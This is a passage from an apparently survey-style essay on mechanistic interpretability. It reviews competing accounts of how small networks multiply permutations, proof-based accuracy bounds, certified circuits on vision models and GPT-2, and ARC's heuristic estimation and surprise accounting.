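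On this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y and multiplies them in its hidden layer. For each candidate z, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes z and takes the trace as z's logit. The logit is largest when z = xy, because doing xy and then undoing it changes nothing.

Their main network seemed to use only two representations. One uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the other is a single number that records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The traces of these representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and their entries accounted for over 99.9% of the variation in the numbers stored for x and y. Erasing whatever in the hidden layer corresponded to the 4 × 4 matrix of xy raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 from spreading the probability evenly over all 120 answers. Erasing what the proposed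 algorithm doesn't use made no difference. However, the matrix of xy accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the outputs of the neurons that supposedly computed it.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup but reached a different conclusion. They proposed that each neuron tests whether xy belongs to a particular set of permutations, such as those that move a card from position 1 to position 3. For three cards there are nine such sets, one for each combination of start and end positions, and a permutation can be identified by which sets contain it. These sets are cosets, each formed by taking a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group, such as the permutations that leave position 1 alone) and combining all its members with the same permutation.

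A neuron can test whether xy moves the card in position 1 to position 3. Suppose y moves the card in position 1 to position j, and x moves the card in position k to position 3. The neuron stores −j for y and +k for x, and xy makes the move only if these sum to zero. In the example above, j and k are both 2, so the sum is −2 + 2 = 0 and xy makes the move. When the sum is positive, the neuron lowers the logits of all candidates that move the card in position 1 to position 3. When the sum is negative, the neuron outputs 0, so other neurons have to cover that case.

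Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on the permutations of six objects. For more than 99.2% of the neurons, the stored numbers varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all permutations, and usually they barely varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except 1 × 1 matrices. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence would look the same if their account were correct. For the 4 × 4 representation, for example, the trace is one less than the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, so a network that counts shared cosets would produce logits that correlate with traces.

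### Interventions that gave the same answer twice

To support the coset account, Stander and colleagues changed the networks in several ways and checked that accuracy responded as they expected. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these experiments on networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of this group are the group itself and the one that contains only 0, so these networks cannot be using the coset method.

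| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the numbers stored for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one of the two | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Output the sum's absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also reduced the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had considered this a strange property that the matrix account doesn't predict. But every result was the same in networks where the coset account is impossible, so the experiments are weak evidence for the coset account in networks where it is possible.

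### How the neurons fit together

Wu and colleagues found two regularities that both earlier papers had missed. The neurons in a circuit all use the same list of numbers for the middle positions. Each combination of start and end also has its own neuron or group of neurons, and the total strength is the same for every combination. With three cards, for example, a circuit could have nine neurons that share the list 1, 2, 3.

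Together, these neurons give each candidate z a penalty. For each card, let p be the position where y puts it, and q the position from which x would move it to its final position under z. The card adds q − p to the penalty if this is positive, and nothing otherwise. For the right answer, p and q are equal for every card, so there is no penalty. In the earlier example, y puts the three cards in positions 2, 1 and 3. For the candidate that leaves all the cards in place, the cards would have to be in positions 1, 3 and 2. The differences q − p are −1, 2 and −1, so the penalty is 2. The other wrong candidates get penalties of 1 or 2.

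The differences always add up to zero, because p and q each run through all the positions once. A wrong candidate therefore has at least one positive difference and gets a penalty. The positive differences also add up to as much as the negative ones, so taking absolute values doubles every penalty and makes the network more confident in answers that were already right.

Both earlier papers described individual neurons correctly. In the matrix account, the three cards are the corners of the triangle, and the matrices permute these corners. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that the matrices permute in this way a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. They proved that the numbers a neuron stores for one input fit their ρ-set account if and only if they fit both earlier descriptions.

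The accounts still conflict about how the neurons produce the logits. If the network computed traces, all candidates that differ from xy by a single swap would have the same logit. In the three-card circuit, the three such candidates have penalties of 1, 1 and 2, so the circuit finds the right answer without computing a trace.

The ρ-set account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learn one 4 × 4 representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit for the common one needs at least 5², or 25, neurons, while the other needs 10², or 100. Across all the representations, the fewer neurons a complete circuit needs, the more often networks learn that representation. The size of the matrices had failed to predict this order.

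### What the proofs guaranteed

Wu and colleagues turned their account into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network:

1. It receives labels that assign each neuron a role in a circuit, and checks that the labels have the required structure.
2. It builds an idealized network that follows the labels exactly.
3. It runs the idealized network on a single input to find the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer. On every other input the penalties are the same, only attached to different candidates, so the lead is the same too.
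4. For each of the 14,400 inputs, it calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
5. It counts the inputs on which the lead is large enough to survive that difference. Their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

As in Gross and colleagues' proofs, the guarantee remains true even if the labels are wrong, though wrong labels can lower it. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to run the real network on every input. The saving should increase for larger groups, because the computation grows with the square of the group's size instead of the cube.

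The researchers trained 100 networks on S₅, with an average accuracy of 100%. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and close to 0% for about half, with an average of 50.4%. When the researchers inspected the networks, they found that a different 45 departed from the ρ-set account, either because the neurons didn't share one list of numbers or because some combinations of start and end were missing. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for practically all of the overall average, so the 45 that departed had guarantees close to 0% on average. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to prove bounds. Even more networks, 78%, departed from the account for the group of 60 even permutations of five objects.

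Wu and colleagues also wrote a proof based on the coset account, which guaranteed 0% for every network. The coset account doesn't determine exactly which numbers the neurons store, so the proof had to assume the worst about whatever the account left open. The right answer still led in the idealized network, but by less than the possible difference between the idealized and real networks. The coset account also doesn't cover the bias, a fixed amount that the network adds to each logit. To keep this omission from deciding the result, they trained new networks without a bias, but the guarantee was still 0%. They didn't build a separate proof for the matrix account, but objected that it doesn't explain how the neurons multiply matrices.

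### What a better bound shows

A tighter bound from the same or less computation is a reason to prefer an explanation, and anyone can check it by running both programs, whichever account they find more natural. A bound also remains valid when it is the best of several attempts. Wu and colleagues generated labels for each network several times and kept those that gave the highest bound. A test on sampled inputs would have required a correction for this selection, but here every attempt produces a valid guarantee.

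But the bounds did not settle the original dispute. Neither account yielded a useful bound, and the researchers reconciled the two by studying the weights. The proofs then showed for which networks the new account was complete enough to guarantee high accuracy.

A guarantee of 0% also doesn't show that the coset account is false. Both earlier descriptions of individual neurons fit all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, including those that the ρ-set account doesn't explain. So a description that was true of every network still got 0% each time, because it left out too much to prove that the network gives the right answers.

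The proof may also have been clumsy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, since no fixed procedure turns an informal explanation into a proof. They treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but not a poor bound as strong evidence against one. The mean+diff trick, which doubled a guarantee for the largest-number network, shows how much the prover's skill can matter. The same team wrote the proofs for its own account and for the rival coset account, whose defenders could reasonably want to try writing a better proof.

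The comparison also depends on which behavior the proof covers. When Wu and colleagues tried to bound the loss instead of the accuracy, they got no meaningful result even from the ρ-set account. They had adapted methods designed for accuracy, and they expect better loss bounds to require new methods.

Two explanations can also tie. Wu and colleagues also describe their circuit as drawing a boundary that separates the right answer's matrix from all the others. This description involves the same arithmetic and gives the same bound, so it doesn't matter that the bound can't distinguish the two. A tie matters more when explanations agree on everything the proof uses but disagree elsewhere. For example, rival theories of what directs the largest-number network's attention could tie under the cubic proof. And if one explanation gives a tighter bound while the other gives a shorter proof, they can't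 be ranked without deciding how much extra computation a tighter bound justifies.

### Compact proofs and the virtues of an explanation

*Evaluating Explanations* starts from this dispute, and Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* when they call for standard audits. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that without agreed criteria, researchers must either suspend judgment between two such accounts or choose by taste. They draw on the philosophy of science for a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The list includes accuracy, simplicity, connecting separate observations, appealing to general laws, and fruitfulness, which is success with data that nobody had when the explanation was devised.

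Another virtue is being hard to vary, which they define for an explanation E using the quantity

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability of the observed data if E is right, and k(E) measures E's complexity. E is hard to vary if no small edit increases this quantity. Adding a special case to rescue an explanation, for instance, has to improve the fit by more than it adds in complexity.

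They rate four methods by how well each takes the virtues into account: grouping similar inputs or activations, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis, and compact proofs, their name for the method of Gross and colleagues. They conclude that compact proofs are promising because the method favors explanations that are accurate, simple, and precise in their predictions, and because a useful bound generally requires explaining the causal steps. They find circuit analysis weaker at connecting different behaviors and at deriving general laws.

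The rating isn't an independent endorsement, since Jaburi co-wrote the study that reconciled the two accounts. It also relies on two questionable substitutions. First, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define accuracy as how well an explanation predicts the data, but the bound measures how often the network is provably right. The coset account got a bound of 0% even though it predicted the pattern of stored numbers well. Second, proof length is a doubtful measure of simplicity, because a short explanation can take a long time to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

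An explanation can also be fruitful without improving a proof's bound. The ρ-set account explained why networks learn some representations rather than others, but this didn't affect any of the bounds, because each bound concerns a single trained network. And as long as proofs about language models yield no useful bounds, researchers can't use bounds to settle disputes about those models.

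## What do certificates for circuits guarantee?

The proofs by Gross and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues guarantee a network's accuracy. Two methods from 2026 give guarantees about circuits instead. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan prove that a circuit's output stays close to its network's on every input in a small region. In *Certified Circuits*, Alaa Anani and colleagues bound how much a few of the examples used in a circuit search can affect the result.

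### Agreement throughout a region

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs. It either proves that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output or finds one that does. Engineers mostly use verifiers to show that tiny changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer.

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to compare a circuit with its network. Let G(z) be the network's output on input z, and let C(z; a) be the circuit's output when the removed parts have the values a. The researcher chooses some inputs x₁, ..., xₖ, a tolerance δ and a distance ε. The region R contains every input within ε of a chosen one. For images, this means that no pixel differs by more than ε. A circuit is input-robust if, for one fixed choice of a (all zeros in the experiments),

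|C(z; a) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in R.

Verifiers accept only one network at a time, so the researchers build a combined network. They copy the circuit, fix the removed parts of the copy at a, and connect the copy to the same input as the original network. The combined network returns both outputs, and the verifier looks for an input in R on which they differ by more than δ.

A toy example shows why the network and the circuit have to share an input. Suppose the network outputs 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1), and the circuit keeps only the first term. For x between 0.5 and 1.1, the network's output runs from 1 to 2.3 and the circuit's from 1 to 2.2. A verifier using only these ranges would have to allow for a difference of 1.3. But since both receive the same x, the first term cancels, leaving max(0, x − 1), which is at most 0.1 on this range. Modern verifiers therefore bound each neuron by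 linear functions of the input instead of by a plain range. When those bounds are too loose, the verifiers split the region into cases, for instance by whether a neuron is on or off, and bound each case separately.

The second definition is about the values that replace the removed parts. Let A(z) be the values that those parts have when the full network runs on z. A circuit is patching-robust if

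|C(xⱼ; A(z)) − G(xⱼ)| ≤ δ for every chosen input xⱼ and every z in R.

Here the circuit always runs on the chosen input, while the full network runs on z to supply the values of the removed parts. The guarantee covers every value that inputs in R can produce in those parts. This addresses the complaint that a circuit's score depends on an arbitrary choice between replacing them with zeros, averages or samples.

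How much a certificate guarantees depends heavily on how large R is, though. In the experiments of Hadad and colleagues, the replacement values come from nearly identical copies of the same picture, unlike in resampling ablation. If R contained only the picture itself, the removed parts would keep their original values, and every circuit would pass, even one with no parts. The results show this effect on handwritten digits, where patching-robust circuits averaged 23.2 neurons when pixels could change by 0.05 but only 11.3 when they could change by 0.005.

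### Results on four vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested four small networks. Three are image classifiers, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates control values for a taxiing aircraft from synthetic runway images. They derived each circuit from three inputs that the network handled well. For the classifiers, all three inputs belonged to the same class.

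The search starts with the whole network and goes through its parts one at a time, from the output backwards. It removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the rest still meets the definition. The comparison method searches in the same order but checks agreement only on the three pictures themselves. The researchers then used the verifier to check whether the circuits from this sampling-based method were input-robust.

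| Task | Parts in the network | Largest pixel change | Sampling-based circuit: size | Share input-robust | Certified circuit: size | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

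The sampling-based search took less than a second. All certified circuits are robust by construction, since the search never removes a part without a proof. The percentages leave out the few cases where the verifier timed out.

Most sampling-based circuits therefore failed somewhere within a change that a person would barely see. But this comparison makes sampling look worse than it has to. A search that removes as many parts as the tolerance allows tends to leave little margin. If it stops when the difference on one picture is 1.95 and the limit is 2, a slightly altered picture may give 2.01, and the circuit counts as not robust. A search that also checked a few hundred altered copies of each picture might have done much better without any proof. The circuits were not very different. On digits, a certified circuit added about four neurons to the sampling-based one and left out about one.

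The results for patching robustness were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed, depending on the task and ablation. For photographs, the verifier ran out of time on 31% of these checks. The certified photograph circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they left out very little of the network.

The researchers also defined "agreement" narrowly. For the classifiers, they compared only the logit of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. Suppose the network gives a picture of a seven a logit of 9 for "7" and 4 for "1". A circuit that gives 8 for "7" and 10 for "1" would pass, although it answers "1". They therefore repeated the digit experiment with stricter requirements. When they required the correct digit to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, certified circuits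 averaged 12.0 neurons. When they required all ten logits to stay within 4 of the network's, the average rose to 28.1 of 34.

Guaranteeing a circuit over a larger region of inputs also tends to make the circuit larger, so on these networks a small circuit seldom has a broad guarantee. Allowing pixels to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01 raised the average size of a digit circuit from 15.8 neurons to 28.8. On runway images, allowing changes of 0.01 instead of 0.005 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit.

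### Four grades of minimality

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. It has six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs, with the removed components set to 0. The grades run from weakest to strongest:

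- Quasi-minimal: there is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit. The whole network qualifies because it needs v₁, even though it could lose v₆.
- Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks the circuit. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} qualifies, although removing v₂ and v₃ together would leave v₁, which works alone.
- Subset-minimal: removing any combination of components breaks the circuit. {v₂, v₄} qualifies, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂ and neither component is enough alone.
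- Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit has fewer components. Only {v₁} qualifies.

(The paper's own example of the weakest grade is the circuit of the first five components. But removing any one of those five breaks it, so it also meets the next grade.)

Minimality doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Five circuits in this network are subset-minimal: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The pairs compute x₂ through different steps than v₁ does.

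The grades also differ in how many faithfulness checks they require. The table gives the maximum number for the digit network and for GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections.

| Grade | Search | Checks for 34 neurons | Checks for 32,491 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Repeatedly halve the range | 6 | 15 |
| Locally minimal | Try every part, and start again after any removal | 595 | 528 million |
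| Subset-minimal, under a condition | Try every part once | 34 | 32,491 |
| Cardinally minimal | Try every subset | 17 billion | 2^32,491 |

The halving search comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, who also introduced quasi-minimality. The search lists the parts in some order and removes the first half. If the rest is still faithful, it tries removing more, and otherwise less. It stops at a point where removing one more part breaks the circuit. The search is fast, but its result can be useless. On the XOR network, in the order given above, it returns all six components.

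The condition for subset-minimality is that faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network violates this condition because {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under two further conditions, faithfulness is monotonic if it requires both input robustness and patching robustness. The first is that the region supplying the replacement values contains the region of inputs, which a researcher can arrange. The second is that any reachable values of some parts can occur together with any reachable values of other parts. Real networks can easily break the second condition. For example, if two neurons copy the same pixel, no input can give them different values.

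If faithfulness is monotonic, there is also a shortcut to the smallest circuit. Suppose that removing b and c together from the full network breaks it. Then every faithful circuit must contain b or c, because a faithful circuit with neither could be expanded into that broken network, which monotonicity rules out. A group like {b, c} is called a blocking set. If the blocking sets found so far are {a}, {b, c} and {c, d}, the smallest set that includes a member of each is {a, c}, so every faithful circuit has at least two parts. If {a, c} also passes the verifier, it is a smallest circuit.

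The researchers tried this on 50 digit pictures, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. This meant up to 6,579 checks per picture, each with a 30-second limit. No circuit from the one-pass search was smaller than the bound, as the theory requires, and some matched it. In one run, the method returned a circuit with no neurons. It passed the test because, for that picture, region and tolerance, nothing in the network needed to respond to the picture. The researchers excluded this case from their results.

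### How large a network can a verifier handle?

These counts treat each check as a single step, but a check is itself a hard problem. Neurons that output 0 for negative sums can imitate logic gates, so someone can build a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a given logical formula. A circuit that keeps nothing and always outputs 0 matches that network on all inputs of zeros and ones only if nothing satisfies the formula. Fast methods can decide this for formulas like those in the 2-SAT network of Palumbo and colleagues, but no known method is fast in every case if clauses can have three variables. Verification is NP-hard for this kind of reason, and Hadad and colleagues cite Adolfi and colleagues, among many others, for the broader finding that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute.

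Verifiers may still succeed on particular networks even though verification is hard in the worst case. They have improved steadily, helped by an annual competition in which teams run their tools on shared problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organizers evaluated all the tools on hardware of equal cost, and teams had to choose their settings before seeing the final test sets. Hadad and colleagues use the leading verifier from the 2024 competition, and could replace it with a better one without changing the rest of their method.

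According to Hadad and colleagues, the best verifiers can handle networks with about a million parameters and routinely certify moderately large image classifiers, but transformers remain a major challenge. Their own four networks were smaller. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and the traffic-sign network, the largest, has about 273,000, judging by its layer sizes. The Qwen model in which Rai and colleagues looked for circuits has seven billion, about 7,000 times as many as the best verifiers can handle. Comparing a circuit with its network makes the problem bigger still, because the verifier must process two copies at once, or three when it checks both kinds of robustness.

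Language models pose a further difficulty that faster software won't solve. A slightly altered image is still an image, but text is made of discrete tokens, so most points in a region around the numbers that represent a token correspond to no text. A guarantee about that region might hold and still cover no other sentence a user could type.

### Stability when the examples change

Anani and colleagues avoid these limits because they prove nothing about the network. Their guarantee concerns a discovery method, which can be any procedure that takes a set of examples and returns a list of parts, and it has four steps:

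1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability p.
2. Run the discovery method on whatever is left.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments) and record how often each part appears in the resulting circuits.
4. Certify a part as "in" if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits and as "out" if it is missing from more than a share τ. Abstain on the rest.

The certified circuit consists of the parts certified as "in". The recorded shares are only estimates, so the method requires enough evidence that the true share exceeds τ. It uses one batch of deletions to guess whether each part is in or out and a fresh batch to test the guess, with a correction for testing thousands of parts. This gives 99.9% confidence that all the decisions are correct.

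An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The number of edits r that the guarantee covers is

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces r examples. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove all r of them, and what is left is the same as it would have been without the replacements. The discovery method then returns the same circuit. Even if it returns the worst possible circuit in every other case, a part's share can fall by at most 1 − p^r. A part that started above τ therefore still has a majority if

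τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5, or p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ.

Taking logarithms gives the formula. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, p^r has to be at least 0.55. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, the guarantee covers five edits. Raising τ adds at most one more, because even a τ just below 1 requires p^r to exceed 0.5, and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Covering more edits requires a higher deletion probability, which leaves the discovery method with fewer examples.

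The argument shows only that a certified part keeps its majority. Anani and colleagues claim more. They state in their theorem that every certified decision stays the same, and in their introduction that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged". Neither claim follows from their proof, and a simple example contradicts both. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers one edit. Suppose the discovery method selects a certain neuron unless one particular picture is among the examples. On a dataset without that picture, the neuron appears in every circuit and is certified as "in". If the picture then replaces one example, it survives deletion 40% of the time, so the neuron's share falls to 60%. That is still a majority but below 95%, so the certification method abstains and the neuron drops out of the certified circuit after one edit.

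The valid guarantee is weaker but still useful. After up to r edits, a majority of the random subsets would still select any part certified as "in" and leave out any part certified as "out". These edits can make the method abstain on a certified part, but they can't reverse its decision. Parts on which the method originally abstained have no guarantee and may enter the circuit after an edit.

### Results on ResNet, ViT and GPT-2

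Anani and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-101, an image classifier, with 50 pictures for each of 100 classes. Each circuit was a selection from 3,840 channels, and the ordinary discovery method kept the channels it scored as most relevant. With p = 0.6, each random subset contained about 20 pictures, and the guarantee covered one edit. To measure a circuit's accuracy, they set all other channels to zero and counted how often the remaining network gave the right class.

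| Test pictures | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels kept, ordinary | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pictures used to find the circuits | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| Objects in unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Blurred pictures | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
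| Objects outside the network's classes | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes parts that are harmful, not just unnecessary. As evidence, they show what activates the channels in some circuits. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels on which the method abstained respond to hands and wrists. Certified circuits were also more accurate than circuits chosen by majority vote over the same random subsets, so the gain didn't come from averaging alone.

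But the accuracy measure has a serious flaw, because the researchers test each circuit only on pictures assigned to its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. A tendency to name its own class could explain how a circuit can score 94% on pictures where the whole network scores 7%. The last row of the table makes that explanation more plausible. Its pictures show objects that belong to none of the network's classes, so the score of 98% means that the circuits nearly always named their own class wrongly. Without a count of such false alarms, the table can't show whether certified circuits recognize their concepts better or are just more inclined to name them.

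On ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, the best accuracies of the two kinds of circuit never differed by more than about two percentage points.

For GPT-2 small, the ordinary method was the gradient-based one whose instability Méloux and colleagues measured. The tasks were the one about Mary and John, a harder version of it with longer prompts, and the later-years task. On prompts like those used in the search, both kinds of circuit reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones needed 58%, 38% and 75% fewer connections. On prompts with added distractions, the certified circuits were as accurate as the ordinary ones or slightly more accurate, and the largest gain was on the harder task (91% against 85%). The right answer in these tasks varies from prompt to prompt, so a circuit can't score well by always giving the same one. However, the researchers chose the circuit size, the deletion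 probability and τ that gave the best test results, which tends to make the results better than they would be on fresh prompts.

The guarantees for GPT-2 cover between 8 and 59 edits, on a dataset of only 100 prompts. To cover 42 edits or more, the researchers set p, the chance of deleting each prompt, to 0.99. A random subset then contains one prompt on average, and 37% of the subsets (0.99^100) are empty. Even at the lowest τ they used, a connection must appear in more than 85% of the circuits to count as "in", so it can qualify only if the discovery method also selects it when given no prompts. The software could redraw empty subsets, but then the argument behind the formula fails. For 59 replaced prompts, the chance that the deletions remove all of them and leave at least one other prompt would be 29%, not the required 55%.

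Protection against that many edits is also hard to justify, because replacing 59 of 100 prompts about Mary and John with addition problems changes the task, and a good discovery method should then return a different circuit. Larger datasets avoid the problem of empty subsets. With 1,000 pictures per class, each random subset contained about ten pictures, and ResNet circuits with a guarantee for 59 edits still scored higher than ordinary ones.

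The method is fast. Finding one ResNet circuit took 1.0 seconds, and certifying it with 1,000 random subsets took 2.4 seconds, because the software computes each picture's scores once and reuses them. Anani and colleagues expect the method to work for larger language models but have not tested it on any.

### What neither certificate covers

The two guarantees are independent. A circuit may match its network around three pictures of a seven even if three other such pictures would have led to a different circuit. A discovery method may return the same list of parts after any edit even if those parts fail to reproduce the network's output.

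A stable circuit can still be wrong. If a discovery method ignores the examples and always returns the same 50 neurons, each of those neurons gets a certificate for any number of edits, because every random subset gives the same circuit. A more realistic failure occurs when all the examples share a feature. If every crocodile picture in the dataset shows water, neurons that detect water will appear in nearly every circuit, and replacing one picture won't change that. Random deletion can expose cues that occur in some of the examples, such as the wrists in pictures of watches, but not cues that occur in all of them.

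Agreement near chosen inputs does not establish what a circuit computes either. Suppose the network's logit for "7" stays between 8 and 12 throughout the region around three pictures of sevens. A circuit that ignores the picture and always outputs 10 would stay within 2 of the network throughout that region, so it would be input-robust with a tolerance of 2 without recognizing sevens. Including pictures of other digits would rule this circuit out, but it would not show how a circuit that passes recognizes a seven. In both methods, the concept's name comes from the labels on the examples and appears nowhere in the proofs.

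Anani and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that readers could mistake certified circuits for complete accounts of a model's behavior, and they say that the guarantees hold only for a particular dataset and a particular kind of change. But they also write that their circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts", which goes beyond anything they prove. Hadad and colleagues are more cautious. They present their pictures of what the circuits respond to as informal illustrations, and they list the limited reach of current verifiers as a limitation of their method.

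The case for both methods is that they remove failures other researchers have documented. Input robustness requires every point in the region to pass, so a circuit that matches its network only on average, like the one Miller and colleagues examined, would fail. Abstaining on unstable parts addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. Anani and colleagues argue that a circuit that changes when its dataset is slightly edited can't be expected to work on new kinds of input. Results from Rai and colleagues count against this last argument, because circuits that shared only about half their connections often worked on each other's prompts.

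In Pollock's terms, each certificate rules out a specific undercutting defeater. A proof of input robustness rules out the objection that a circuit matches its network only on the exact pictures tested, at least within the region the proof covers. A stability certificate rules out the objection that a neuron is in the circuit because of one odd example. Neither certificate rules out the objection that the crocodile circuit detects water rather than crocodiles.

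## What can support a mechanism claim when proof is out of reach?

Nobody has a useful proof about how a deployed language model works, and people who accept this disagree about what should replace proof. Some researchers want arguments that give a best estimate and stay open to correction. Others want authors to state their assumptions, or want a community to keep checking results after publication. Still others would judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task rather than whether it is true.

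### Presuming independence

A worst-case proof has to allow for small errors that all add up, even when most of them actually cancel. ARC's alternative is to assume that the unexplained parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a relation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the rule for any two quantities X and Y. With no information about how they are related, estimate the average of their product as

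E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 in which x and x + 2 are both prime. Mathematicians have not proved that there are infinitely many. A number near x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x, so treating the primality of x and x + 2 as independent gives each x a probability of about 1/(ln x)² of starting a pair. Adding this up for every x from 2 to a million predicts about 6,250 pairs.

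The two events are related, though, and each relation that someone points out changes the estimate:

1. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The estimate rises to about 12,500.
2. If 3 doesn't divide x, it divides x + 2 half the time instead of a third of the time. This multiplies the estimate by (1/2) / (2/3), or 3/4, and gives about 9,370.
3. If 5 doesn't divide x, it divides x + 2 a quarter of the time instead of a fifth. This multiplies the estimate by 15/16 and gives about 8,780.
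4. The same correction for all larger primes gives about 8,250.

The true number is 8,169. The first correction was valid but made the estimate worse on its own. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any method of this kind, however good.

The rule can also fail completely. It again predicts about 6,250 pairs below a million when the two primes are consecutive numbers, x and x + 1, and it gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounted for bad luck but not for the possibility that the person making the estimate had overlooked something.

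Christiano and colleagues want to turn this reasoning into a formal procedure, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a statement and any number of arguments and always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker accepts a statement only when given a valid proof. They list six properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and an irrelevant argument should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

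Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. ARC gives the example of a neuron that detects curves in an image and sends its output to a second curve detector in a later layer. The weights between them suggest that the first neuron drives the second. A proof would have to show that no third neuron cancels the effect, while a heuristic argument assumes there is none unless someone finds one. ARC also reworked the cubic proof for the largest-number network as a heuristic argument, approximating the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds were. However, unlike a proved lower bound, an estimate can exceed the true accuracy.

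### Surprise accounting

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by how much surprise it removes. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The total surprise of an explanation is the number of bits needed to state it plus the surprise that remains once someone accepts it.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs and feed into one final gate. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs.

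| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

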